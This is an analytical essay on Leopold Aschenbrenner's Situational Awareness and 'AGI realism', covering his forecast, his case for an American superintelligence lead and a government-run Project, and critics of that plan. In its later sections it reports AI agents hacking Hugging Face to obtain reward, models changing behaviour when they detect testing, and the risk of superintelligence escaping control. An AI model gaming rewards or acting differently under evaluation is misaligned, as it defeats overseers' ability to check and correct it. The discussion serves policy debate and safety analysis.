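# Aschenbrenner's "AGI realism": the case for an American lead in superintelligence, its critics and its influence

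## What AGI realism says and which two camps it rejects

AGI realism is the view that the United States should treat superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as a matter of national security and build it first. Its supporters expect such AI within a few years and consider its dangers serious but manageable. The name comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He offered the view as an alternative to two groups he considered unserious: people who want to stop advanced AI, and people who want to speed it up with little or no restraint.

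Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, a since-disbanded group that studied how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024, and Woo and Palazzolo, reporters at The Information, wrote that the alleged reason was leaking. According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner said that he had sent board members a memo on the company's weak defences against foreign spies, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for the firing. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that his concerns "did not lead to his separation", according to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The series came out in June, and Aschenbrenner also released it as a 165-page PDF.

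### The forecast underneath

Aschenbrenner's political argument rests on a three-step forecast. The first step is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the mental work of skilled people. For Aschenbrenner, that means above all the work of AI researchers. He calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", based on counting orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. The computing power used to train the largest models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, and better algorithms added roughly as much again, so "effective compute" was growing about tenfold a year. He adds gains from what he calls "unhobbling", such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can carry out long tasks on a computer. By his rough comparison, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2) to that of a smart high-school student (GPT-4) in four years, and he expects another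 jump of that size by 2027.

The school-age comparison is the weak point in Aschenbrenner's argument, because a machine can pass a teenager's exams without being able to do everything the teenager can. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, a mostly sympathetic retelling, notes the objection that he narrows general intelligence to success on tasks such as exams and programming problems.

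The second step is the intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI ability once AI systems do most AI research themselves. In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner points out that AI researchers read papers, think up experiments, run them and interpret the results, all on a computer, so automating their work doesn't require robots. He estimates that the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He assumes that a million times the labour would speed up progress only tenfold, because experiments also need computing power, which will stay scarce. He thinks automated researchers could therefore make ten years of algorithmic progress in a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, that is a 100,000-fold gain.

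The third step is superintelligence, AI far more capable than the most capable humans, by about 2030. If the last tenth of a researcher's job proves hard to automate, Aschenbrenner expects a delay of a couple of years, with the tenfold acceleration arriving by 2028. He presents this sequence as the most likely scenario, but a very uncertain one.

Most of the position depends on the forecast, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. His *The Leopold Model* (2024) goes through the argument claim by claim and concludes that without this kind of take-off there would be no case for a trillion-dollar computing cluster or a government takeover. Better security at the laboratories and faster permits for power plants would still be worth having.

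### The three tenets

Aschenbrenner sets out AGI realism in less than a page of his closing chapter, *Parting Thoughts*. The first tenet is that "Superintelligence is a matter of national security". He expects it to be the most powerful weapon humans have ever built, and he wants the country to stop treating the companies that build it as ordinary software start-ups. He also predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the American government will lead the effort, in what he calls The Project. Scholars of international relations call this sort of move securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures become acceptable.

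The second tenet, "America must lead", contains nearly all the practical demands, including one for more electricity. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projects that the largest training cluster of about 2028 will draw 10 gigawatts, as much as a small or medium-sized American state. He expects its successor of about 2030 to draw 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of current US electricity production, and to cost over a trillion dollars. He thinks natural gas can supply the power, and calculates that the 2030 cluster would need about 1,200 new wells, which 40 rigs could drill in under a year, and about $100 billion of gas-fired power plants. The obstacles he sees are climate commitments, environmental review and slow permits for transmission lines, which he calls "entirely self-made". He would prefer clean energy but puts national security first.

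Aschenbrenner argues that these clusters must be in America or close democratic allies. Gulf monarchies were offering cheap power and ready money at the time, but he opposes building the core infrastructure there. He argues that physical access would make theft easier, and that a ruler could seize the data centre once the race got tense, or gain leverage from even an unspoken threat to do so. He is less worried about making chips abroad, which he likens to having uranium deposits there, than about putting an AGI data centre abroad, which he likens to storing the finished bombs there.

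The other half of the second tenet concerns espionage. In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner argues that AI laboratories must protect their model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Algorithmic secrets are the research breakthroughs behind it. He considered these secrets the more urgent problem in 2024, warning that without better security, key breakthroughs would reach China within 12 to 24 months. He wants data centres with no connection to outside networks, researchers working in rooms built for classified material, security clearances, reduced freedom for staff to leave, and constant test attacks by the National Security Agency or a similar body.

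Aschenbrenner accepts that these precautions would slow American research, even though AGI realism can look like a call to go faster. A precaution that slows one company by 10 per cent hurts it against its commercial rivals, but he argues that the country is better off keeping 90 per cent of its pace than having the results stolen as they appear. He wants the United States to have a "healthy lead" over China. He thinks a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin to get safety right, while a lead of one or two months would leave none.

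The third tenet begins, "We need to not screw it up." Aschenbrenner worries that people might use superintelligence to destroy one another, or that they might lose control of it, since he describes it as an alien species that "we cannot yet fully control". The technical side of the control problem is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. He gives alignment its own chapter and calls it unsolved but solvable. Still, this tenet is less detailed than the second. He calculates how many gas wells the power supply would need, but when he turns to loss of control in the closing chapter, he asks for good people and a new level of seriousness.

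The second tenet is also in some tension with the third. On the same page, Aschenbrenner asks whether the free world will prevail and remarks that AIs will soon be running the world. A reader signing as Kifla04, commenting on an early review, wondered what it could mean for the free world to prevail if AIs are running the world. The answer has to be that the AIs will run it on behalf of whoever built them, so the second tenet depends on success at the third.

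### The pause advocates

Aschenbrenner calls people who want frontier AI development halted or sharply slowed "doomers"; a more neutral name is pause advocates. He credits them with seeing AGI coming years before others did, but argues that their thinking has become rigid and lost touch with how modern AI works. He also calls their proposals "naive and unworkable" and says they have no answer to the danger of an authoritarian state reaching AGI first. He cites claims of 99 per cent odds of doom and calls for an indefinite pause as examples.

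The best-known statement of this camp's most extreme position is Yudkowsky (2023), *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, which called for shutting down all large training runs worldwide, with no exemption for governments or armies. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written about the control of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. In March 2023 an open letter asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and he declined to sign it because he thought it asked for too little.

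His reason, in the text that TIME published, is that the work must succeed the first time. In other fields people can fail, learn and try again, but if the first system powerful enough to kill everyone is misaligned, nobody will be left to learn from it. He saw no plan for succeeding the first time, and a huge gap between what AI could do and what anyone understood about controlling it. He argued that the whole field would close tomorrow if it were held to the standards engineers apply to a bridge.

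It is fair to call this policy unworkable, at least as a political forecast, and Yudkowsky comes close to agreeing when he writes that he and his partner would see it as a miracle. But he doesn't ignore authoritarian states, as his camp is accused of doing. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, he wants nuclear-armed allies to accept some risk of nuclear exchange if necessary to prevent large training runs. That may be reckless, but it does address what to do about a country that refuses to stop. Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky disagree about China because they disagree about whether anyone can control a superintelligence. If nobody can, it hardly matters which country builds it.

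Aschenbrenner also treats the camp's most extreme members as representative of the whole. The six-month letter called only for a temporary pause, and its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in the field. People can support a pause while putting the chance of doom far below 99 per cent.

### The accelerationists

The opposite camp calls itself effective accelerationism (e/acc) and wants AI developed as fast as possible. Aschenbrenner agrees that progress must continue but criticizes its members far more harshly than he does the pause advocates. He calls them dilettantes who want to build small products on top of other companies' models and who claim to defend American freedom while taking dictators' money. His only substantive argument against them is that they deny the risks by denying AGI. If AI will only ever be "cool chatbots", there is nothing to fear,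 but also not much to accelerate, so he calls them the true stagnationists.

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, made the accelerationist case in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023. He holds that technology and free markets are the source of nearly all improvement in human life and that AI can solve problems of every kind, including disease. He concludes that slowing AI down causes deaths that AI would have prevented, and he likens this to murder. He counts "existential risk" among the slogans of a long campaign against technology. In an essay a few months earlier, he had argued that the fear of a machine deciding to kill people is confused, because a machine is not alive and wants nothing.

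Aschenbrenner's charge of denying the risk fits Andreessen well, but his charge of denying AGI does not. In his manifesto, Andreessen looks forward to an "intelligence takeoff" that will raise human abilities to unimagined heights, which is far more than better chatbots. He rejects the idea that a very capable machine would have aims of its own. That is a substantive claim about AI, and Aschenbrenner does not answer it in his closing chapter. Aschenbrenner also names nobody in his charges about small products and dictators' money.

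On policy, Aschenbrenner is closer to the accelerationists than the insults suggest. Like him, Andreessen wants America and its allies to be strong, and wants fewer rules that impede building. Aschenbrenner also supports his argument about espionage by quoting Andreessen's assumption that China had fully penetrated the American laboratories. But in response to the danger, Aschenbrenner would put researchers under surveillance and expects the state to take charge, and an accelerationist would fight both. Aschenbrenner agrees with the pause advocates that superintelligence may be close, that nobody yet knows how to control it, and that the companies building it don't take the danger seriously enough, but he recommends going ahead.

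### Had the smartest people converged?

Aschenbrenner writes that "the smartest people in the space" have converged on AGI realism, but he cites no survey and doesn't list them. In the introduction, he thanks several prominent researchers for "formative discussions", including Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, but this doesn't show that they endorse his view. One of those he thanks, James Bradbury, supplied what Aschenbrenner calls perhaps the most compelling argument against a fast intelligence explosion: if extra research effort speeds up progress so much, why do tens of thousands of academic researchers add so little to what the leading laboratories achieve?

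A few paragraphs after the claim, Situational Awareness makes a much weaker one, that there is "a fairly wide spectrum" of views in San Francisco and that many people there "take very seriously the possibility" that events will unfold as Aschenbrenner describes. That is believable, but it is agreement about a forecast, and one can take the forecast seriously and still reject all three tenets, as Yudkowsky would.

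Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had known Aschenbrenner on the Superalignment team, reviewed the series on his blog within days, under the same title, *Situational Awareness*. He called it one of the most extraordinary documents he had ever read and could not imagine anyone in the national security establishment reading it calmly. He was more critical in the comments. When a reader objected that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, and that a race with China was therefore about the worst possible plan, Aaronson conceded that Aschenbrenner had "only pretty weak rebuttals". He cared about the scenario because AI that helps bad people do terrible damage might arrive decades before AI that decides to do such damage itself, though he was not sure Aschenbrenner would endorse that reason. On whether each further gain in intelligence might eventually require more resources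 than anyone could obtain, he wrote that "we genuinely don't know".

Kannegieter (2024), writing for the national security site Lawfare, thought the claim that AGI was imminent rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

After showing Aschenbrenner a draft, Mowshowitz found their views closer than he had supposed. He agreed about securing the laboratories and building data centres in America, but not about pushing faster towards superintelligence, because he thought the path Aschenbrenner recommends "too frequently dooms humanity". Both men accepted that pressing ahead without solving alignment means everyone loses. Mowshowitz attributed much of their remaining disagreement to how hard they thought alignment was. He said many of his own conclusions would change if he were as hopeful about it as Aschenbrenner, and that enough doubt about it would change Aschenbrenner's.

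## Why Aschenbrenner thinks an American lead is the path to safety

Mowshowitz objected that pushing faster towards superintelligence makes the danger worse. Aschenbrenner relies on the healthy lead, which he thinks would let America slow down when something looks wrong. He makes this case mainly in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness. In its strongest form the argument has five steps:

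1. Superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons.
2. China can compete for it, by outbuilding America and by stealing American algorithms or model weights.
3. A dictator with superintelligence could make his rule permanent, so it matters who gets there first.
4. A treaty between near-equals would not hold, because a country that cheated in secret could win everything.
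5. Only a large lead therefore leaves time for safety work, and once everyone can see that America will win, it can offer China a deal.

### The military advantage

Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would be worth twenty or thirty years of ordinary progress. He illustrates the effect of such a gap with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, which was well dug in and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops and tanks. But the coalition had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

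Technology alone doesn't explain those figures. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) drew on new histories of the war and on computer simulations of one of its tank battles under changed conditions. He concluded that the new weapons did so well because Iraqi mistakes gave them openings. Against a more skilful defender, coalition casualties would probably have reached or exceeded the prewar forecasts, most of which were more than ten times the actual losses. The US Marines fought mainly in 1960s tanks without the new sights or armour, yet lost fewer tanks than the Army. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would supply skill as well as hardware. That is plausible, but the Gulf War is no longer much evidence for it.

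Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, but Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome a nuclear deterrent too. He expects better sensors to find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones to sabotage them, and robot factories to turn out thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. As an early example he cites Iran's attack on Israel in 2024, when defenders reportedly stopped 99 per cent of some 300 missiles. That rate is excellent against conventional warheads, but if the missiles had been nuclear, the 1 per cent that got through would have meant about three nuclear explosions.

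Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction will slow things down. Yet much of his later argument depends on superintelligence bringing a decisive advantage. If the advantage were large but not decisive, a country would gain less by cheating on a treaty and could survive coming second.

### A rival close behind

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought Chinese language models were at best as good as those from second-tier American labs. He compared China's position to Google's in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out and Google seemed hopelessly behind but had the resources to catch up.

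His case that China can do the same begins with chips. Chinese factories could make 7-nanometre chips, an older grade that was good enough for Nvidia's processors a few years before. Huawei's version gave perhaps a third to a half as much performance for the money. He thought China could afford this because making the chip is only a small part of a data centre's cost. Electricity worried him more. Over the previous decade, China had added about as much generating capacity as the whole United States has, while American capacity had barely grown.

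Aschenbrenner thinks America's advantage is in algorithms. He estimates that in a few years this advantage might be equivalent to having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger, enough to outweigh anything China could build, unless China steals the algorithms. He thinks China could make use of stolen algorithms, though some people argue they are useless without the practical know-how of the engineers who developed them. He says Chinese labs already know how to run large training jobs, and that the missing recipe could be explained in an hour's phone call.

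The argument is awkward here because Aschenbrenner needs China to be close enough to justify an emergency response but far enough behind for America to slow down. He reconciles the two by making the size of the lead depend on security. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a podcast interview released alongside the essays, Patel doubted that the lead would be as long as two years. Aschenbrenner replied that it would be if the laboratories locked down their secrets, but a few minutes later he said that "the secrets probably won't be locked down."

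There are good reasons for his pessimism. RAND, an American policy research institute, notes that algorithmic insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads, so they are far harder to contain than model weights. Patel added that competing researchers often invent the same thing at about the same time, without theft. The two-year lead therefore requires a level of secrecy that Aschenbrenner himself didn't expect to see.

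### A dictatorship without end

Past dictators needed soldiers, policemen and informers, any of whom might turn on them. Aschenbrenner fears that a ruler with superintelligence would need no such people. Robots would do the policing and never join a coup, and AI systems would use near-perfect lie detection to check every citizen for disloyalty. He told Patel that a doubter like Gorbachev would never rise to the top of such a system. In a footnote to the *IIIc. Superalignment* chapter of Situational Awareness, he suggests that authoritarians might dominate "for billions of years".

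Aschenbrenner says that he believes in democracy because he doesn't know what the right values are, and that free societies can notice their mistakes and change course. He bases his case for an American lead on this rather than on American values being better. This is a better reason than patriotism, but it is also a reason to oppose anyone gaining sole control of a superintelligence, including an American president or chief executive. He accepts this about chief executives, and it is one of his main reasons for wanting the state involved.

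### Why he expects a treaty to fail

Aschenbrenner calls the obvious alternative, an agreement between America and China to go slowly, "fanciful" because he thinks it would not survive cheating.

He contrasts partial disarmament with total disarmament. Nuclear arms control in the 1980s cut the number of warheads from 60,000 to 10,000, in the round numbers he gave Patel. If one side had then secretly built another 10,000, it would have gained very little, since the other could still have destroyed it in reply. A rogue state that went from no bombs to one would not have upset the balance either. But if the agreed limit had been zero, a single hidden bomb would have given its owner power over everyone else, and every government would have had a reason to build one first. He sees something similar in the 1930s, when Germany could quickly build a dominant air force because its neighbours had largely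 disarmed.

Aschenbrenner thinks an AI treaty would resemble the agreement at zero. If both countries paused just before the intelligence explosion, neither would have a decisive weapon, but each would be only months away from one. "Breakout", the arms-control term for a dash past an agreed limit, would take those few months and might be decisive. Even a government that didn't want to cheat would fear that the other side was about to. He adds that any government convinced enough about superintelligence to worry about its safety would also see how valuable it would be.

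The argument makes a stronger case that countries would want to cheat than that they could do so undetected. Patel pointed out that satellites can see a giant data centre, that its electricity use is hard to hide, and that it can't move about like a submarine. A country that caught another cheating could destroy the site with a cruise missile. Aschenbrenner replied that the data centres would be exposed to attack, which doesn't answer the point about monitoring. He gave a better answer elsewhere in the interview, where he said it is hard to tell a data centre that trains new models from one that only runs existing ones, so inspectors who knew where the machines were might still not know what they were being used for.

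Cheating also pays only if the cheater can control what it builds, which is the point on which Aschenbrenner and Yudkowsky disagree.

### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner wants time because he expects the usual method of controlling AI, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail just when failure becomes most dangerous. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training strengthens the behaviour they approve of, so it stops working once people can't judge the answers. In Situational Awareness, he imagines an AI that writes a million lines of code in a programming language it has invented. No human rater could tell whether the code contained a hidden way in for attackers.

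In an intelligence explosion, AI might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it in less than a year. Aschenbrenner's plan is to make the first slightly superhuman systems trustworthy enough to do alignment research, then use them to work out how to control their more powerful successors. Somebody has to check each stage before the next begins, which might mean delaying for six months or moving much of the available computing power from making AI more capable to making it safe. Either would use up some of America's lead.

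Aschenbrenner compares a two-year lead with a two-month lead but doesn't work through the numbers, so the following example is not his. Suppose America pauses development for six months to work on safety while China continues at the same pace. If America began 24 months ahead, it would still be 18 months ahead when it restarted, but if it began 2 months ahead, it would restart 4 months behind. If Chinese research was by then running ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects during an intelligence explosion, those 4 months would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace, and a government that believed superintelligence decides wars would not pause if it meant falling that far behind.

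If Chinese spies copy the model weights on the day the break begins, and China has enough chips to make full use of them, the 24-month lead and the 2-month lead both fall to zero. If America still takes its six-month break, it ends the break six months behind. Aschenbrenner therefore treats security as a condition of safety, because without it a country can spend years building a lead and have none left when it needs to slow down.

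### The offer to China

Aschenbrenner wants the race to end in a deal once it is clear that America will win. America would offer China a guarantee of non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits, and in return China would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous technology. He expects China to agree because it would know it couldn't win, and he expects America to make the offer because China might attack if it were losing and desperate.

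In the interview with Patel he added an agreed ratio of computing power, "enforced with opposing AIs or whatever". He didn't name a figure, but his other remarks suggest China's share would have to be small. Earlier he had imagined Gulf states seizing a quarter of the world's AI computing power, leaving America with three times as much. He called this "not that great of a ratio", since the equivalent of 33 million very clever scientists might be enough to invent terrible biological weapons. But the smaller China's share, the more it would have to rely on America keeping its word. When Patel wondered how such a promise could be credible, Aschenbrenner said AIs would help with enforcement.

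The timing is a bigger problem, because America would make its offer when it was about to become unbeatable, which is also when China would have most reason to strike. Aschenbrenner writes in Situational Awareness that, at least at first, "the incentives for first-strikes will be tremendous". A country that had fallen behind would have a short time to disable its rival's data centres before the rival acquired drone swarms or an impenetrable missile defence. China would also expect to lose its nuclear deterrent if it waited, assuming Aschenbrenner is right about the military advantage.

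He told Patel that America would probably have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation, as Eisenhower and Kennedy did to protect West Berlin. "It's a terrible option," he said. He also noted that he expected AGI in the same years that many observers feared an invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips come from. He uses these risks to argue against a close race. But a wide lead doesn't remove China's motive to attack, because that motive comes from the prospect of losing completely. Beijing would have to receive the offer and believe it before fear led it to attack.

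### The Project

A lead over China helps with safety only if American developers can use it to slow down. A company two years ahead of China but two months ahead of an American competitor would still be in a race. In "The Project", chapter IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner doubts that start-ups with commercial rivals will hold back together, or that private firms can keep out a determined state's spies. He concludes that the government will have to take charge.

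Aschenbrenner thinks regulation suits slower progress, and that managing an intelligence explosion would be more like fighting a war than supervising an industry. Writing safety standards takes years, while the situation in an intelligence explosion might change every week. He imagines officials who must decide, from ambiguous test results, whether to delay the next training run by three months. Then they hear that China has stolen the model's weights and begun its own intelligence explosion.

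Aschenbrenner expects the Project to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Cloud companies, AI laboratories and the government would work together in a joint venture, and the laboratories would merge more or less voluntarily. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) reports that no such merger had taken place by May 2026. He doesn't rule out literal nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll, but doesn't think the Project requires it. Under his plan, a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and power. Private companies would develop civilian uses after the initial danger had passed, as Boeing went from bombers to the 707 airliner. When Patel asked what ordinary people would have left to trade with the owners of robot factories, Aschenbrenner said he didn't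 know and that it would "be rough".

He is more definite that the government, rather than a company, should give the orders. If superintelligence is a weapon, he argues, leaving it with a chief executive is like giving him the nuclear arsenal, and a company's board is a poor safeguard. He points out that AI laboratories' special governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested, an allusion to the OpenAI board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in 2023. Courts, Congress and the military chain of command have lasted much longer. The Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, was kept secret even from the vice-president, but Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved this time and suggests that the Senate should confirm the key officials.

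Patel asked why anyone who distrusted Altman with such power should trust Donald Trump with it. Aschenbrenner replied that American institutions have survived for over two centuries, even though the army could always have overpowered the public. But he says those institutions are strong partly because generals can refuse unlawful orders, and his own account of dictatorship describes robot forces that never refuse. His answer is to train the AIs to follow the constitution, which would make American democracy depend on alignment, the problem that the lead was supposed to buy time to solve.

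He proposes two groups of international partners. The inner group is modelled on the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb and promised not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without joint consent. Britain would contribute Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea would contribute their part of the chip supply chain, and other NATO countries would contribute their industry. He hopes that allies with a say would also act as a check on the US government. The outer group is modelled on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, and would be open to dictatorships. Its members would receive the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that nobody would use it to attack them. In exchange, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept restrictions on technology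 with military uses.

Aschenbrenner calls his main claim about the Project "descriptive", meaning that the government will step in whether or not anyone likes it. Even if that forecast is right, it can't show that a government project would be safer. In the same chapter, he also recommends the Project as "the only sane one" of the available options, which needs separate support. He offers some in his arguments about espionage and the chain of command, but concedes that he isn't confident the government would be competent.

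Aschenbrenner makes one argument for a government takeover that rests on his forecast of it. If a takeover is coming anyway, an early one leaves time to secure the laboratories and prepare the people in charge. Patel argued that the government should instead wait until it knows how fast AI is moving, because nationalisation is very hard to undo. Aschenbrenner replied that nobody was going to nationalise the laboratories tomorrow, and that the government would probably act too late.

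## Objections from safety researchers and arms-race sceptics

Some critics think forecasts like Aschenbrenner's help bring about the race they predict. He says he is only describing what governments will do, but he wrote the series to persuade people. Other critics accept much of the forecast but object to the plan, because they doubt that anyone could control a superintelligence built by America, or that China would let America finish building it.

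### Does talk of a race help cause one?

The idea that it does comes from securitisation theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). In their account, a danger becomes a security issue when someone with authority declares that it threatens the survival of something people value, and the audience agrees. The size of the danger doesn't determine whether this happens. Road accidents kill far more Americans than terrorism does, but it was terrorism that led to mass surveillance and detention without trial.

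A government that sees superintelligence as a threat to the nation will try to get it before its rivals do, while one that sees it as a threat to humanity has a reason to agree on limits with them. Situational Awareness leans towards the first view. In the scenario that Aschenbrenner says "most keeps me up at night", the main danger is that China or another adversary steals the model weights of an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion. The text also uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" 6 times, though these counts are weaker evidence because Aschenbrenner also gives alignment a chapter of its own.

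In his doctoral thesis, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023), the political scientist Nathan Sears examined how this choice had worked out in ten cases: the international control of atomic energy, nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, the ozone hole, nuclear winter, global warming, the campaign to prohibit nuclear weapons, AI, the climate emergency and the loss of biodiversity. When the great powers thought mainly about their own security, they generally failed to deal with the threat to everyone. They did better over the ozone hole and, in part, over biological weapons and nuclear proliferation.

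This pattern doesn't show that talk of national security caused the failures. Governments are most likely to invoke national security when a rivalry is already bitter and the technology is useful in war, and those conditions make agreement hard whatever anyone says. No army needed the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The ban on biological weapons is a doubtful success, because the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, the kind of cheating Aschenbrenner expects.

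Sears argued that a threat to humanity is automatically a threat to every nation, so a government that cared about national survival ought to remove it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), who oppose a race, reject part of this reasoning in *The Manhattan Trap*. In their example, America could build a superintelligence now, with a 10 per cent chance that it would escape control and kill everyone. If America holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China builds one, which the American government considers just as bad. A government that cares only about national survival will go ahead, because 10 per cent is less than 20. But it should hold back if an agreement could bring the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

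So much depends on what each government expects the other to do, and talk of a race can change those expectations. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China, even if it isn't racing now, may feel compelled to race if the idea of a race takes hold. They note that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and that groups with inside knowledge and something to gain have exaggerated foreign threats before. Lindsay (2025), who puts the chance of AGI close to zero, says in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that defence contractors also profit from the alarm.

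Aschenbrenner's best reply is that the incentives would produce a race whatever he wrote. If superintelligence wins wars, governments will want it once they understand that. But his plan also requires officials to slow down after years of hearing that the nation's survival depends on winning, and the precedents aren't encouraging. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and in the late 1950s American politicians were alarmed by a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that didn't exist. The difficulty of slowing down is a better objection than the claim that essays cause arms races, because it applies even if the race was coming anyway.

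### Does a lead help if nobody can align a superintelligence?

Rob Bensinger replied to the series on 6 June 2024. He works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. A colleague wrote in *Situational Awareness Summarized* that Bensinger's reply represented the typical MIRI view. Bensinger agrees with Aschenbrenner on many points. He thinks superintelligence may be 5 to 15 years away, that the companies building it don't take the dangers seriously, and that they should guard their secrets much better.

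But he thinks that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current knowledge, everyone will die, so a two-year lead over China would not help. He wants America to lead an international alliance that bans AI smarter than people. As a first step, governments could confine frontier development to a few monitored computing clusters. The terms would be the same for every country that signs, with no exemption for governments. Companies could still rent the machines, and governments could shut the work down later.

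Bensinger also thinks his plan, a ban, is easier to carry out than Aschenbrenner's. He argues that Aschenbrenner's needs scientific breakthroughs within months, in a field that has moved slowly, and a large bureaucracy that applies them correctly under pressure, whereas a ban needs governments to prohibit something, which they do all the time. Bensinger's critics reply that he first has to convince every major government that catastrophe is likely, and that the ban then has to hold while chips and algorithms keep improving. Which plan looks more reckless depends on the chance of losing control of superintelligence. At 5 per cent, a worldwide ban gives up a great deal to prevent an unlikely outcome, but at 90 per cent nearly any alternative to building superintelligence is better.

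Aschenbrenner doesn't claim that today's alignment methods would be enough. Aaronson called Aschenbrenner's rebuttals weak, citing as an example the argument that alignment had gone better than expected so far.

That argument is harder to make in 2026. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems will knowingly break rules to obtain a reward, citing August 2026 reports by OpenAI and the evaluation group METR on how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They add that leading models can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour, citing OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra. This is a particular problem for Aschenbrenner because his plan requires people to check each generation of AI before trusting it to work on the next. However, people did catch these failures, and a failure in a current system doesn't prove that a superintelligence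 can't be aligned.

Some critics who are much less pessimistic than MIRI also doubt the plan. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) write that if a "full-throttle" version of automated AI research begins, loss of control is "highly likely and the default". None of the three is an opponent of the industry: Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They recall that before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more rather than fall behind.

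The healthy lead is supposed to relieve that pressure, but only a government that cares about alignment will use its lead to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues point out that the Trump administration has announced its pursuit of "global AI dominance" while showing little concern for whether a superintelligence would be properly aligned.

### Would rivals let America win?

Katzke and Futerman grant, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments know it. China might then strike first, as Aschenbrenner also fears. They think China might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited.

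They see only three ways for America to avoid this danger:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence means. But then it isn't racing, and America has no need to.
- America hides how close it is. But a project of this size uses so much electricity, equipment and skilled labour that China would probably notice.
- China holds off because it thinks it can still win. But then the race must be close, and America has no time to spare for safety.

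On this view, a healthy lead makes the problem worse because it takes away China's hope of winning. Better security has a similar effect, since China has more reason to attack if it can't keep up by stealing the research.

Katzke and Futerman argue that pursuing a decisive advantage also raises the risks of losing control of the AI and of a coup at home. Such an advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability, since slow progress would give other countries time to catch up or interfere. But methods of control are most likely to fail during a sudden leap. And if the project succeeds, the few people in charge will have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, which would make a coup much easier.

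The list of three escapes omits a fourth that seems quite plausible. Chinese leaders could take AI seriously enough to compete but not believe in superintelligence strongly enough to start a war over it. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence of it. They also find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. They aren't wholly reassured, because America risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. An intelligence explosion visibly under way might change a government's mind very quickly.

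Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, where each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 points and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. Verification would help by giving each side reason to expect the other to hold back.

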